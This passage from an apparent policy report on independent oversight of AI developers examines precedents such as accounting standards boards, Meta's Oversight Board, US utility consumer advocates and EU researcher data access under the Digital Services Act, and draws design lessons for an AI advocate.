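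His model is the board that writes international accounting standards. Professional bodies founded its predecessor, a committee in London, in 1973, and for 25 years it was effectively a club. The SEC refused to recognize the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board replaced it, with full-time members who gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but has no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

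The history supports Gadinis's claim that an industry club can become more independent, but it also shows that the club needed a government to force the change. The SEC could make demands because companies wanted access to American investors. An AI standards board would need similar pressure from a regulator, and in the United States that regulator would now answer to the president. Politicians can also pressure a private board. After the European Union threatened to change the London board's rule on valuing banks' assets during the 2008 financial crisis, the board loosened the rule within days, without its usual consultation. A standards board also has no inspectors, so Gadinis's plan would still need a law to give the auditors access.

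Meta created its own overseer, the Oversight Board, which began work in 2020 and reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022, so the company could not easily punish a decision by stopping the next payment. Meta must obey the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but it can reject the board's advice on wider policy.

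The board's secure funding did not guarantee it access to information. In 2021 it reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump and asked how the company treated prominent users. It later learned from press reports how extensively the "cross-check" program shielded such users from normal enforcement, and concluded that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming. The board also has little say over the company's most important decisions. Meta ended its American fact-checking program in January 2025, and the board complained afterwards that it had acted hastily. An AI developer could copy the trust fund fairly easily, but its overseer would also need a legal right to documents and the freedom to choose what it reviews.

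### Comparing the design choices

Appointment rules and fixed terms protect an overseer mainly where the law still restricts dismissal, such as in an American state or Britain. If five members served five-year terms, with one term ending each year, a new government would need three years to appoint a majority. In a US federal agency, the president could now dismiss all five at once, though the Senate would have to approve their replacements. Having a board choose the overseer, as Ohio does for its consumer advocate, could make the overseer more independent of the governor, and a compulsory fee on developers would make it less dependent on annual budgets.

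Cooling-off periods are useful but can make recruitment harder, though less so if the overseer pays former staff while they wait. If ten inspectors left each year and each received $300,000 for a year's wait, the overseer would pay $3 million a year. The rule should cover anyone who has seen a developer's secrets or judged its models, and should apply to jobs at rival developers too. New staff who come from a developer should sell their shares in it and stay out of decisions about it for a year or two.

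Random assignment and publication rights may be the most valuable protections for a federal overseer, because they don't depend on an official's job security. A president can fire the person who runs a lottery, but would have to interfere openly to change the result. Publication also lets outsiders look for signs of capture, such as an evaluator that never criticizes one developer. The PCAOB's rules weaken this protection, because the board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. This encourages firms to fix problems, but investors may never learn the problems existed.

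| Design choice | Stronger arrangement | Main protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | More than one institution shares the choice, and some members come from outside AI | Against control by one government and a shared outlook | Disagreements can leave seats empty |
| Term | One long, fixed term, staggered across members | Against officials seeking reappointment | Little use where the president can dismiss members at will |
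| Budget source | A compulsory fee on developers, set by law for several years | Against pressure from developers, donors and annual budget votes | The legislature can still change the law |
| Auditor assignment | Random choice from a qualified pool, a flat fee and unannounced rechecks | Against developers shopping for a lenient auditor | Too few qualified evaluators |
| Cooling-off period | A paid wait of at least a year, with share sales and recusal for new staff | Against favors in return for jobs | Discourages some experts from joining |
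| Publication rights | The overseer publishes its own findings, and a neutral official reviews redactions | Against suppression by a developer or government | Some findings are too dangerous to publish |

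## What utility consumer advocates have achieved

Utility consumer advocates have worked in enough American states, for long enough, that economists can estimate their effect. They appear to modestly reduce the profits that regulators allow utilities, which probably saves customers several times what the advocates' offices cost. The evidence for this is weaker than the offices' own savings claims imply. An AI advocate would be harder to evaluate, because its main successes would be harms that never happened.

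### The effect on allowed profits

Most of the research concerns the allowed return on equity, which is the yearly profit a regulator lets shareholders earn on the money they have invested in a utility. If shareholders have invested $1 billion and the regulator allows 10 percent, customers' bills have to cover $100 million of profit a year. Regulators have much discretion over the percentage, so an advocate with good evidence can change it.

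In 2006, for example, the Illinois electricity company Commonwealth Edison asked for a return of 11.0 percent. The Citizens Utility Board, which represents customers, hired an expert who used a different valuation method and testified that 11.0 percent was too high. The commission's staff recommended 10.19 percent, and the commission allowed 10.045 percent. The commission commented on the value of the board's approach, but other evidence could also have influenced the decision, so economists look for a pattern across many cases.

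In an early study, *Interest Group Representation in Administrative Institutions* (2002), Holburn and Spiller examined electricity rate reviews from the 1980s and found that an advocate's presence lowered allowed returns by 0.19 to 0.37 percentage points. In *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (2013), Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller extended the work to 1,349 reviews of 186 utilities between 1980 and 2007. They adjusted for factors including interest rates, fuel costs, state politics and the size of the regulator's staff.

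Utilities can also choose when to ask for an increase, and one that expects a hostile hearing may wait. The cases that go ahead are therefore disproportionately ones in which the utility expects to do well. Fremeth and colleagues corrected their estimate for this by calculating the chance of a review in each year. After the correction, the average utility's allowed return was 0.45 percentage points lower if the state had an advocate. The reduction was 0.59 points for a utility that supplied a whole state, perhaps because advocates concentrate on the largest companies.

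The average utility in their data had $1.75 billion of equity in 2007, so the yearly saving for its customers would be:

$1.75 billion × 0.0045 = $7.9 million

The average advocate's office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million in 2009. The saving from one average utility would therefore be roughly four to eight times the cost of the office, and most states have more than one utility. The saving for each household is small, at $6.12 a year. The calculation leaves out any spending that an advocate persuaded the regulator to disallow, which would add to the benefit. It also leaves out what the utility spends on answering the advocate, some of which customers may pay.

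RMI cites a much larger saving of 3.6 percent, or $42 a year per household. This figure comes from another part of the same study. Households in states with advocates paid less relative to businesses, so most of the $42 came from other customers, not from the utility's profits. The estimate also depends on only three states that created offices between 1990 and 2007, and Fremeth and colleagues advise caution about it. Holburn and Spiller's earlier work found the opposite, linking advocates to relatively lower rates for industry. The evidence that advocates reduce utility profits is therefore better than the evidence that they shift costs away from households.

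### Why some states created advocates

States were more likely to create a consumer advocate when Democrats controlled both the legislature and the governor's office. *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* (Holburn and Vanden Bergh, 2006) studied 46 states from 1970 to 1995, during which 31 of them passed laws creating an advocate. A typical state had a 2.6 percent chance of passing such a law in a given year, but the chance was about 11 percent if Democrats controlled both.

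Democratic governments were most likely to create a consumer advocate when they expected to lose power. Holburn and Vanden Bergh estimate that those with the weakest prospects of re-election had a 20 percent chance of creating one, compared with less than 1 percent for those with the strongest. They think governments that expected to lose wanted to protect consumers from their successors. Rising fuel costs and similar laws in neighboring states also made governments more likely to create an advocate.

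A simple comparison of states with and without advocates could therefore mislead. A government that created an advocate might also have appointed commissioners who were tough on utilities, in which case utilities' returns would have fallen even without the new office. The comparison could also understate the advocates' effect, because states tended to create them when costs were rising and utilities had better grounds for requesting increases.

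Fremeth and colleagues deal with part of this problem by comparing each state with itself before and after it created an advocate. This removes the effect of any permanent differences between states, but the estimate then depends directly on only the 17 states that created offices during the study period. Florida and Ohio, which had advocates throughout, add little to it. Thirteen of the 17 created theirs between 1980 and 1984, so most of the "before" evidence covers only a few years. Average returns fell across the country from the mid-1980s. The model adjusts for interest rates but not separately for each year, so its estimate of the advocates' effect could include part of the national decline.

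They also checked the result using whether a state had an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints about government. They reasoned that a state with an ombudsman is more likely to fund a utility advocate, but that ombudsmen do not take part in rate cases. This method gave a larger reduction of 0.83 points, but that figure is no more reliable than the first. They suggest that states with ombudsmen are generally more sympathetic to consumers, and that sympathy could lower returns in other ways, such as through the choice of commissioners.

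For the utility with $1.75 billion of equity, the estimates of 0.19 to 0.83 points correspond to $3.3 million to $14.5 million a year. Even the lowest would more than cover a $2 million office, so advocates pay for themselves under any of the estimates, provided they caused at least a good part of the difference, which is likely but not certain.

### Settlements in Florida

Research on Florida shows more directly how an advocate can get results. *Stipulations, the Consumer Advocate and Utility Regulation in Florida* (Littlechild, 2006) examined 233 decisions about the revenues of electricity, gas and telephone companies from 1976 to 2002. In 93 of them, the commission was reviewing whether a company was earning too much. The Office of Public Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, signed a settlement in 29 of those 93.

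The average reduction was $49.6 million with a settlement and $6.7 million without one. Settlements accounted for 77 percent of the reductions by value, or about $1.4 billion, counting one-time refunds at a quarter of their face value. In the mid-2000s the office had about 15 staff and a yearly budget of $2.5 million. At that budget, it would have cost $67.5 million over the 27 years, so it would have paid for itself if it had caused 5 percent of the reductions.

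The averages exaggerate the office's influence, because it had good reason to concentrate on cases where a large reduction was likely. Littlechild points out that both sides like to be associated with good news. The commission could also make large reductions without a settlement. In 1988 the office and the telephone company Southern Bell tried and failed to settle, and the commission then ordered a reduction worth about $290 million by Littlechild's measure. That case accounts for two-thirds, by value, of all the reductions made without the office's signature.

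In *The Bird in Hand*, Littlechild (2007) estimated what would have happened without the electricity settlements by comparing their terms with the commission's earlier decisions, its staff's analyses and, where possible, the parties' opening positions. He concluded that the settlements had reduced electricity revenues by more than $3 billion, and that about three-quarters of that reduction might never have happened without them. This is one economist's judgement, but it is more informative than the averages because it compares each settlement with the likely alternative.

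The companies agreed because they also benefited. In 1999, Florida Power & Light (FPL) accepted a $350 million rate reduction. In return, the deal replaced limits on its profits with three years of revenue sharing, which let the company keep more of what it saved by cutting costs. Some settlements included benefits that the commission had no power to grant, so the office could offer companies a better deal than they would have got from a ruling.

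This worked only while companies wanted the office's signature. Utility Dive describes an earlier FPL settlement with large power users, which the head of the office said would move $50 million of costs onto households and small businesses. *Public counsel, groups opposing Florida rate hike settlement file their own deal* (Ritchie, 2025) reports that the office's rival settlement of 2025 would have cut FPL's $2.5 billion request by nearly half. But FPL could refuse that settlement, and the office had much less bargaining power than in 1999, although its legal duty was the same.

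### The offices' own savings claims

Advocates' offices often report much larger savings than the studies do. Ohio's office estimates that it has saved customers $29 for every dollar it has spent. RMI repeats this figure without explaining how the office calculated it.

A common estimate of an advocate's savings, the amount utilities requested minus the amount the regulator allowed, can be too high because the regulator might have cut the requests anyway. From 1960 to 1975, before Florida's advocate's office was fully at work, the commission allowed only 63 percent of the increases that companies requested. From 1976 to 2002, it allowed $2.41 billion of the $4.64 billion requested, or 52 percent. By the common method, the advocate saved the full difference of $2.23 billion. If the commission had continued to allow 63 percent, however, it would have approved $2.92 billion, and the saving would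 be only about $510 million. Even this figure may be too high or too low, because the requests changed a great deal between the two periods.

Savings claims measured against utilities' requests also grow when utilities ask for more. PowerLines (2026), a group that campaigns on utility bills, found that electricity and gas utilities nationwide requested nearly $31 billion in increases in 2025, compared with $15 billion in 2024 (OK Energy Today, *Utilities Sought $31B in Rate Hikes in 2025, PowerLines Finds*, 2026). If regulators allowed half of the requests in both years, the apparent saving would rise from $7.5 billion to about $15.5 billion, although the advocates would have been no more successful and customers would be paying more.

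An office can also measure its results from a flattering starting point. In 1993 Florida's office agreed to an increase of about $3.5 million for the telephone company Centel. The commission had already allowed a temporary increase of $4.6 million, so the office presented the deal as a reduction. In California, the Public Advocates Office's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists proposing reductions to utilities' requests among its accomplishments, but customers benefit only if the regulator agrees to them.

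### High returns and small offices

Utilities still earn generous returns, whatever advocates have achieved. *Regulated equity returns* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2019) examined 1,596 electricity rate cases from 1980 to 2018. On average, regulators allowed a return 5.1 percentage points above the interest rate on US government debt, which economists treat as risk-free. Carnegie Mellon University, where both researchers worked, puts the gap at about 3 points in 1980 and nearly 7 by the time of the study.

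Shareholders need some extra return because utilities are riskier than government debt. The standard financial model, which many regulators say they use, sets the required return as

required return = *r* + *β* × (*m* − *r*)

where *r* is the risk-free rate, *m* is the expected return on the whole stock market and *β* measures how strongly the utility's shares move with the market. Rode and Fischbeck found that changes in these quantities could not explain why the gap had grown, and the general trend was similar across states.

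Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025), in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, applied a more demanding test by comparing allowed returns with estimates of what shareholders would require. They found that over three decades, allowed returns were one to five percentage points too high, depending on the assumptions. They estimated the excess cost to customers at about $7 billion a year (range $3 billion to $11 billion), and an updated version (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2026) keeps the $7 billion estimate. Regulators also tended to round returns to whole numbers, even though a fraction of a point can be worth millions of dollars.

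These findings are consistent with the estimate that advocates lower returns, because returns might have been even higher without them. But the estimated reduction of 0.45 points is small compared with the excess of one to five points that remained even though most states had an advocate.

Advocates also seem to have made rate reviews less frequent, which may have helped customers less than it appears. Fremeth and colleagues found that utilities in states with advocates were 14 percentage points less likely to have a rate review in a given year, and they think utilities were holding back requests for increases. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that utilities wait longer between reviews when their existing return is favorable. If interest rates fall, as they did for much of the period after 1980, a delay lets the utility keep an outdated, generous return. These delays may therefore have offset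 some of what advocates saved customers in the reviews that took place.

The offices' small size may partly explain their modest results. If all 33 offices in Fremeth's study had the average budget, together they spent $33 million to $66 million in 2009, less than 1 percent of the estimated $7 billion excess. Florida's advocate had about 15 staff when the commission it appeared before had 386.

Saving customers money does not protect an office from cuts. Ohio's governor and legislature cut its advocate's funding by almost half in 2011, and its budget is still below the 2011 level, according to E&E News' *Data center boom raises stakes for consumer advocates*. New York lost its Consumer Protection Board, which had more than 40 staff in the early 1990s, the same year, according to WAMC's *New Yorkers need a utility advocate in their corner* (2025). Inside Climate News' *Georgia Hasn’t Had a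 Consumer Advocate for Electric Ratepayers for 18 Years* reports that Georgia stopped funding its advocate in 2008 and that an attempt to restore the office failed in March 2026.

### Measuring an AI advocate's results

The most transferable finding is that a small office can influence a regulator that has to justify its decisions. American utility commissions must base their rulings on evidence, and a court can overturn a ruling that ignores the advocate's case without good reason. Fremeth and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in Britain, where regulators have more freedom to disregard what advocates say. A law creating an AI advocate should therefore require the regulator to respond in writing to the advocate's evidence.

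Frontier AI also has only a few large developers, which would suit an office that has to concentrate its effort. But an AI advocate would need more money than a typical utility advocate. The Hugging Face investigators' computing alone was worth 20 to 40 percent of an average utility office's yearly budget.

The savings estimates for utility advocates don't apply to an AI advocate. A rate case ends in a price, which researchers can compare with prices in other states and years. If an AI advocate helps to prevent a catastrophe, there is nothing to observe. If it cut the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the chance of ten years without one would rise from about 90 percent to 95 percent, so a decade without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence of whether the office had worked. Counting smaller incidents would help a little, but an effective advocate might cause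 developers to report more of them, which would make the record look worse.

Utility advocates already have a milder version of this problem, because much of the work Katz and Schneider describe takes place outside rate cases and produces no price to compare. An AI advocate could instead count intermediate results and compare each with a suitable baseline.

| What to count | What to compare it with | How it could mislead |
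|---|---|---|
| Changes to a regulator's decision | The draft by the regulator's staff before the advocate submitted evidence | Staff may have anticipated the advocate's arguments |
| Safeguards a developer fixed after the advocate's evidence | The same independent test before and after the fix | Developers may fix the easy problems first |
| Corrections to a developer's safety report | The version the developer first submitted | A developer could leave in minor errors to concede later |
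| Redactions that a judge reversed | All the redactions the advocate challenged | The restored passages may be unimportant |
| Complete answers to the advocate's questions, and the time they took | Answers to similar questions from evaluators working by invitation | The advocate could ask easy questions |

The first two would be the most useful, because they record a change in what a regulator or developer did. In the Illinois case, the final return was almost one percentage point below what Commonwealth Edison wanted, but only about 0.15 points below what the commission's staff had recommended. The staff's draft is a better baseline than the company's request because it gives a more cautious estimate of what the advocate added, and a company can't inflate that estimate by asking for more.

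None of these counts would solve the selection problem. If legislatures created AI advocates mainly after serious incidents, places with advocates would look more dangerous than places without them. An advocate's success rate would also overstate its effect if it chose the weakest safety claims to challenge.

A legislature could avoid some of this by assigning part of the advocate's work at random. Suppose developers submitted 200 specific safety claims in a year. The advocate could examine 100 chosen by lottery, and independent testers could later check all 200 without knowing which ones it had examined. If 30 of the unexamined claims were wrong but only 15 of the examined ones, that would be fairly good evidence that the advocate had made developers' claims more accurate. The advocate would still need to be free to pursue urgent dangers outside the lottery, and those cases would have to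 be left out of the comparison.

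## What researcher access to platforms has achieved

Researchers' legal rights to platform data in the EU are much newer than the rights of American utility advocates, and researchers have obtained much less with them. Some have received public data under the Digital Services Act (DSA), but it was often incomplete and sometimes came only after a lawsuit. By mid-September 2026, no authority had approved an application for non-public data. The clearest result so far is a fine on X, partly for obstructing researchers.

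### Requests for public data

Researchers who want public data under Article 40(12) apply to the company, which decides whether they qualify. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, 2025) found that in the first year companies stalled requests, used inconsistent application forms and supplied unreliable data. An early study by the think tank interface, based on interviews and an online tracker where researchers can report response times and refusals, also found significant hurdles. People with bad experiences are probably more likely to report them, so the tracker is better evidence of what kinds of problems occur than of how common they are.

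Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, surveyed 116 researchers in the spring of 2025 for its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). Of the 27 who had applied to a company's own access program, only two received all the data they asked for, 16 received part of it and nine received none. The regulator recruited respondents through research networks and doesn't present the survey as a formal scientific study.

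Partial data can mislead researchers, who may not know what is missing. Carlos Entrena-Serrano and colleagues (2025) compared TikTok's research interface with videos that users had donated. The interface returned no information on one in eight of those videos, including advertisements and some of TikTok's own official videos. Researchers could still estimate the share of harmful videos if the gaps were random, but if advertisements were more likely to be missing, a study of advertising would be biased even with a larger sample.

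Researchers without a legal right to a platform's data may have to buy access, which can be very expensive. *Regulating pressing systemic risks* (Halil, Kollnig and Tamò-Larrieux, 2025) puts the price of X's top level of commercial access at about $42,000 a month, or just over $500,000 a year.

### Democracy Reporting International's lawsuits

Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a non-profit in Berlin, has twice sued X for public data about an election. The first case concerned Germany's federal election in February 2025. DRI wanted figures such as the reach of posts and their numbers of likes and shares, according to *X Prevents Research on Potential Election Interference* by GFF, a German civil rights group that helped bring the case. The Berlin Regional Court at first ordered X to provide the data, but lifted the order after a hearing in May, almost three months after the election,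 so X never had to hand anything over. heise online's *Data access for researchers* reports that the judges accepted DRI's right to demand data under the DSA but did not think the case urgent enough for an injunction.

DRI started earlier the second time, before Hungary's election of April 12, 2026. X rejected its application on December 12, 2025, a week after the European Commission fined the company partly for obstructing researchers. DRI went to court five days later. The regional court ruled within a week that German courts had no jurisdiction, and DRI appealed, according to the judgment of the Berlin Court of Appeal (2026).

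On February 17 the appeal judges ruled for DRI and ordered X to give it access through an API until June 30, with no limit on the amount of data (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). The order took effect immediately (Cyprus Mail, 2026, *German court orders X to share data on Hungary’s election content*). The ruling came 54 days before the vote, but DRI had asked for access from January 1, so about a quarter of the period it wanted to study in real time had already passed. Elon Musk, who controls X, replied that the company was making its algorithm public and that he was "not sure what more they want" (The Standard, *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research*). DRI had asked for data on posts, which the algorithm's code would not have included.

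The order has expired, but the ruling may help other researchers. Hausfeld, the law firm that represented DRI, writes in *Data access under the DSA* that the ruling recognizes an individual right to data that researchers can enforce in German courts. Without that right, they would have to wait for a regulator to act. But this is one national court's view, and Peers notes that the EU's own courts have not yet settled whether individuals can enforce the DSA against the largest platforms.

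### The Commission's cases

The European Commission has moved more slowly than the Berlin court, but its decisions affect every researcher who wants a platform's data. It opened its investigation of X in December 2023, gave its preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined the company €120 million on December 5, 2025. The fine was for misleading "verified" badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements, and obstruction of researchers. X's terms of service had banned eligible researchers from scraping public data, and its application process had created unnecessary barriers for them.

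In July 2026, the Commission approved X's compliance plan, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). X is also asking the EU's General Court to cancel the fine, and the US government says it will join the case on X's side (Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*). The plan is only a promise, so it should be judged by whether researchers' applications to X start to succeed.

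In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's and TikTok's burdensome procedures and tools often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Both companies could answer the findings or offer commitments before a final decision. In May 2026 the Commission summarized its enforcement on public data in *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). It listed several open proceedings but only two completed results, the fine on X and a set of commitments from the shopping site AliExpress.

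### Applications for non-public data

Researchers tried to use the right to non-public data well before it worked. Between March and June 2024, Halil and colleagues asked the national coordinators of all 27 EU countries for data on how platforms handled illegal content. Six requests concerned platforms based in the coordinator's own country, such as YouTube in Ireland and Zalando in Germany. The other 21 concerned Wikipedia, which had no EU base at the time, so any coordinator could deal with it. None of the 27 requests produced meaningful data, and one authority rejected the request because it was not in the national language. The authorities had some reason to hesitate because the Commission had not yet adopted the detailed rules. The study is therefore better evidence that the right could not be used without a procedure than that the coordinators were obstructive.

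Applications under the detailed rules opened on October 29, 2025. Ireland's regulator, which handles 15 of the 25 services the Commission had designated by the time of the survey, did not publish guidance for applicants until almost four months later (MLex, *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access*, 2026). By May 19, 2026, the coordinators had received 49 applications, mostly for social media data. Their subjects included illegal content, advertising and AI features. A Commission official said that nobody had obtained access yet, but that coordinators were getting closer to granting it after a difficult start (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026).

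The law firm Matheson, which advises companies on the process, wrote in mid-2026 that the Irish regulator had not yet ordered any company to provide data and that one rejection had been reported (*Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*). In the most recent account, a September 16 conference talk recorded by Bruns, the researcher Katrin Weller said that coordinators were asking applicants several rounds of questions and had approved nobody.

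The coordinators' normal deadline is 80 working days, and when Weller spoke, even the newest of the 49 applications was about 85 weekdays old. AlgorithmWatch's request for Google's data on AI Overviews was more than six months past the deadline. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access, but they probably meant its application, since by Weller's account it could not have had the data.

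Without approvals there are no company objections to count, no delivered data and no research based on it.

### Why so few researchers applied

The Irish survey suggested that demand would be much higher. Of the 116 respondents, 103 planned to apply within a year. Together they expected to submit 602 applications, 448 of them in the first six months. After nearly seven months, researchers everywhere had submitted 49, about 11 percent of what this one group had expected to submit in six months.

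Some respondents were no doubt too optimistic, but they had also named practical obstacles:

| Expected obstacle | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Secure and stable funding | 58 percent |
| The application process | 47 percent |
| Meeting the compliance requirements | 45 percent |
| Legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying platforms | 43 percent |
| Lack of infrastructure or legal resources at their organization | 33 percent |

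Only 16 percent had full funding for their planned applications, and 20 percent said their funding was in progress or depended on getting the data. That can leave a researcher stuck, since a funder may want to know that a project will get its data before funding it, while the coordinator wants to know who is funding it before approving it. Only 39 percent had access to a secure processing environment, which researchers might need for sensitive data.

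The authorities are also short of resources. Germany's coordinator, the Bundesnetzagentur, makes the first assessment of many German applications. Moraht (2026), in *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher*, reports that the government plans no new posts for the agency's work on platforms, although the agency now has far fewer staff than it is calculated to need.

### What the research has changed

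The best-documented effects of Article 40 concern access itself. X has a plan to give researchers access, AliExpress has made commitments, and a Berlin court has recognized a right to sue. No public case appears to exist in which research with data obtained under Article 40 led to a fine or a change in how a platform works.

The DSA also requires large platforms to keep public archives of their advertisements, which anyone can search without seeking approval. This let the non-profit AI Forensics work quickly when it used Meta's archive in April 2024 to document a pro-Russian advertising campaign that Meta had largely failed to catch. Later that month the Commission opened proceedings against Meta, partly over deceptive advertising and disinformation. The Commission may already have been preparing the case, so the research was probably only one of its reasons.

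Researchers had less success with Romania's 2024 presidential election. The country's Constitutional Court annulled the first round after reports that a Russian campaign on TikTok had helped one candidate. Halil and colleagues note that researchers tried to investigate through Article 40, but that the delay in putting it into effect seriously hampered them.

### Retaliation against researchers

The 43 percent of respondents who feared repercussions had some reason to. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published research on hate speech on the platform, over the way it collected data. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. X appealed. A small organization can spend a lot of money and time defending itself even against a lawsuit that fails.

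The American government has also acted against critics of the platforms. On December 23, 2025, eighteen days after the Commission fined X, the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, whom it accused of pressing American companies to censor speech. One was Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate and was already a permanent resident of the United States. A judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him. The others were Thierry Breton, the former commissioner in charge of the DSA; the head of the Global Disinformation Index; and two leaders of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse.

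These organizations campaign as well as do research, and neither the lawsuit nor the visa bans were a response to an application for non-public data. Both still affect who is willing to apply. Thirteen percent of the survey's respondents were based in the United States, and many European academics need to travel there for conferences or joint projects. The DSA can make a platform hand over data, but it can't protect researchers from American lawsuits or visa refusals. The survey took place before the visa bans, so the fear may be more common now.

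### Slow start or built-in delay

Nobody has non-public data yet. This may be because the procedure is new, in which case approvals will speed up once authorities and applicants have some experience. Or the procedure may give companies so many ways to delay that researchers with a legal right to data will rarely get it in time for it to be useful.

The delay so far fits the first explanation better, because companies have not yet had a chance to object to a request. Late guidance, understaffed coordinators and repeated questions to applicants have caused the delay. Companies have also contributed through the data catalogues they publish, which Weller described as underdeveloped and highly superficial. A researcher who has to guess what data a company holds is more likely to write an application that the coordinator sends back.

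The second explanation may become more important once coordinators start approving applications. Companies have often stalled when they control the process, as they do for public data, and X refused DRI even after being fined. Companies will be able to ask for amendments, then for mediation. Matheson adds that a company that thinks a researcher isn't entitled to any data may need to challenge the request under Irish broadcasting law, and the firm expects case law to develop quickly.

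The courts have not done much to help companies delay their duties under the DSA. Amazon won a temporary order that delayed its archive of advertisements, but the EU's Court of Justice overturned it. Amazon and Zalando lost challenges to their designation as very large platforms, and their appeals are pending. In October 2026 X lost a case in Ireland's High Court in which it argued that Coimisiún na Meán had exceeded its powers over users' complaints (The Irish Times' *Elon Musk’s ‘X’ loses High Court challenge handling of complaints* (2026)). None of these cases concerned non-public data, but they suggest that going to court does not guarantee a company years of delay.

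Better records would show which explanation is right. Each coordinator could publish the date when every application, including rejected ones, reached each stage. Outsiders could then see how long each application spent with the researcher, the authority and the company. If the first 50 decisions took a year on average and the next 50 took four months, that would strongly suggest a slow start. If coordinators became faster but the total wait stayed the same because companies objected to nearly every request, the design would be at fault.

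Ireland will be useful for comparing companies, because one regulator there supervises TikTok, Meta, Google and X. If similar requests to two of them took 20 weeks and 50 weeks, the regulator's staffing could not easily explain the difference. Researchers should also record whether the data they receive matches the request, since a company could answer on time with a file missing one video in eight.

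### The wait compared with model releases

Almost four years after the EU adopted the DSA, no researcher had used it to obtain non-public data. OpenAI replaced its leading model several times in that time.

| Date | Access to non-public platform data | OpenAI's leading public model |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The EU adopts the DSA | GPT-3, through an API; ChatGPT opens six weeks later |
| February 2024 | The Act applies in full, without the detailed rules | GPT-4 |
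| July 2025 | The Commission adopts the detailed rules | o3 |
| October 2025 | Applications open | GPT-5 |
| September 2026 | No application approved | GPT-6 |

If the DSA had covered ChatGPT from the beginning, a researcher who applied for data about GPT-5 on the first possible day would still have been waiting in mid-September 2026. By then, OpenAI would have moved on to GPT-6.

The wait matters less for some questions than others. A study of whether AI summaries reduce visits to news websites needs several years of records, which stay useful after the model changes. Someone testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks needs the answer while people are still using that model. A finding about an old model can still be evidence about its successor, because developers often reuse data and training methods, but someone would have to repeat the test to be sure.

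Most of the delay came before anyone could apply. Applications opened 36 months into the 47 between the DSA's adoption and Weller's talk, so even instant vetting would have saved only 11 months. Lawmakers who want access to AI models should therefore put a basic procedure in the statute itself, or set a date on which the right begins even if the detailed rules are not ready. They should also fund the authority early enough for it to publish guidance and train staff before the first application arrives.

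An approval should cover a developer's later models as well as the one named in the application. Otherwise researchers could spend months getting permission to study a model, then have to start again when the developer replaces it. The law should also let applicants go to court themselves. DRI's second case took two months from filing to a binding order, despite an initial defeat over jurisdiction, while the Commission took almost two years to fine X. Lawsuits are expensive, and DRI had help from GFF and a commercial law firm, so a right to sue would work best alongside a regulator that enforces access for researchers who can't afford to sue.

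ChatGPT will be an early test. OpenAI must comply with its new duties by January 2027. Its EU base is in Dublin, so applications for its data will join the queue at Coimisiún na Meán. If the regulator met the 80-day deadline, a researcher who applied in the first week of January could have a decision around the end of April. If OpenAI then used every stage open to it, the dispute could last until late August. OpenAI took 13 months to go from GPT-5 to GPT-6 and released several versions in between, so the researcher would probably receive data about a model that customers had already stopped using.

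Voluntary access after the Hugging Face attack was much quicker than access under the DSA would have been. METR and Redwood's investigation covered events up to July 13, 2026, and by August 3 the investigators had seen enough of OpenAI's records to ask for more. A researcher using the DSA's procedure could not have counted on even an initial decision before November. A standing list of vetted researchers, like the one suggested for tests before release, would also help with incidents, especially if the developer had to hand over logs first and argue about the scope afterwards.
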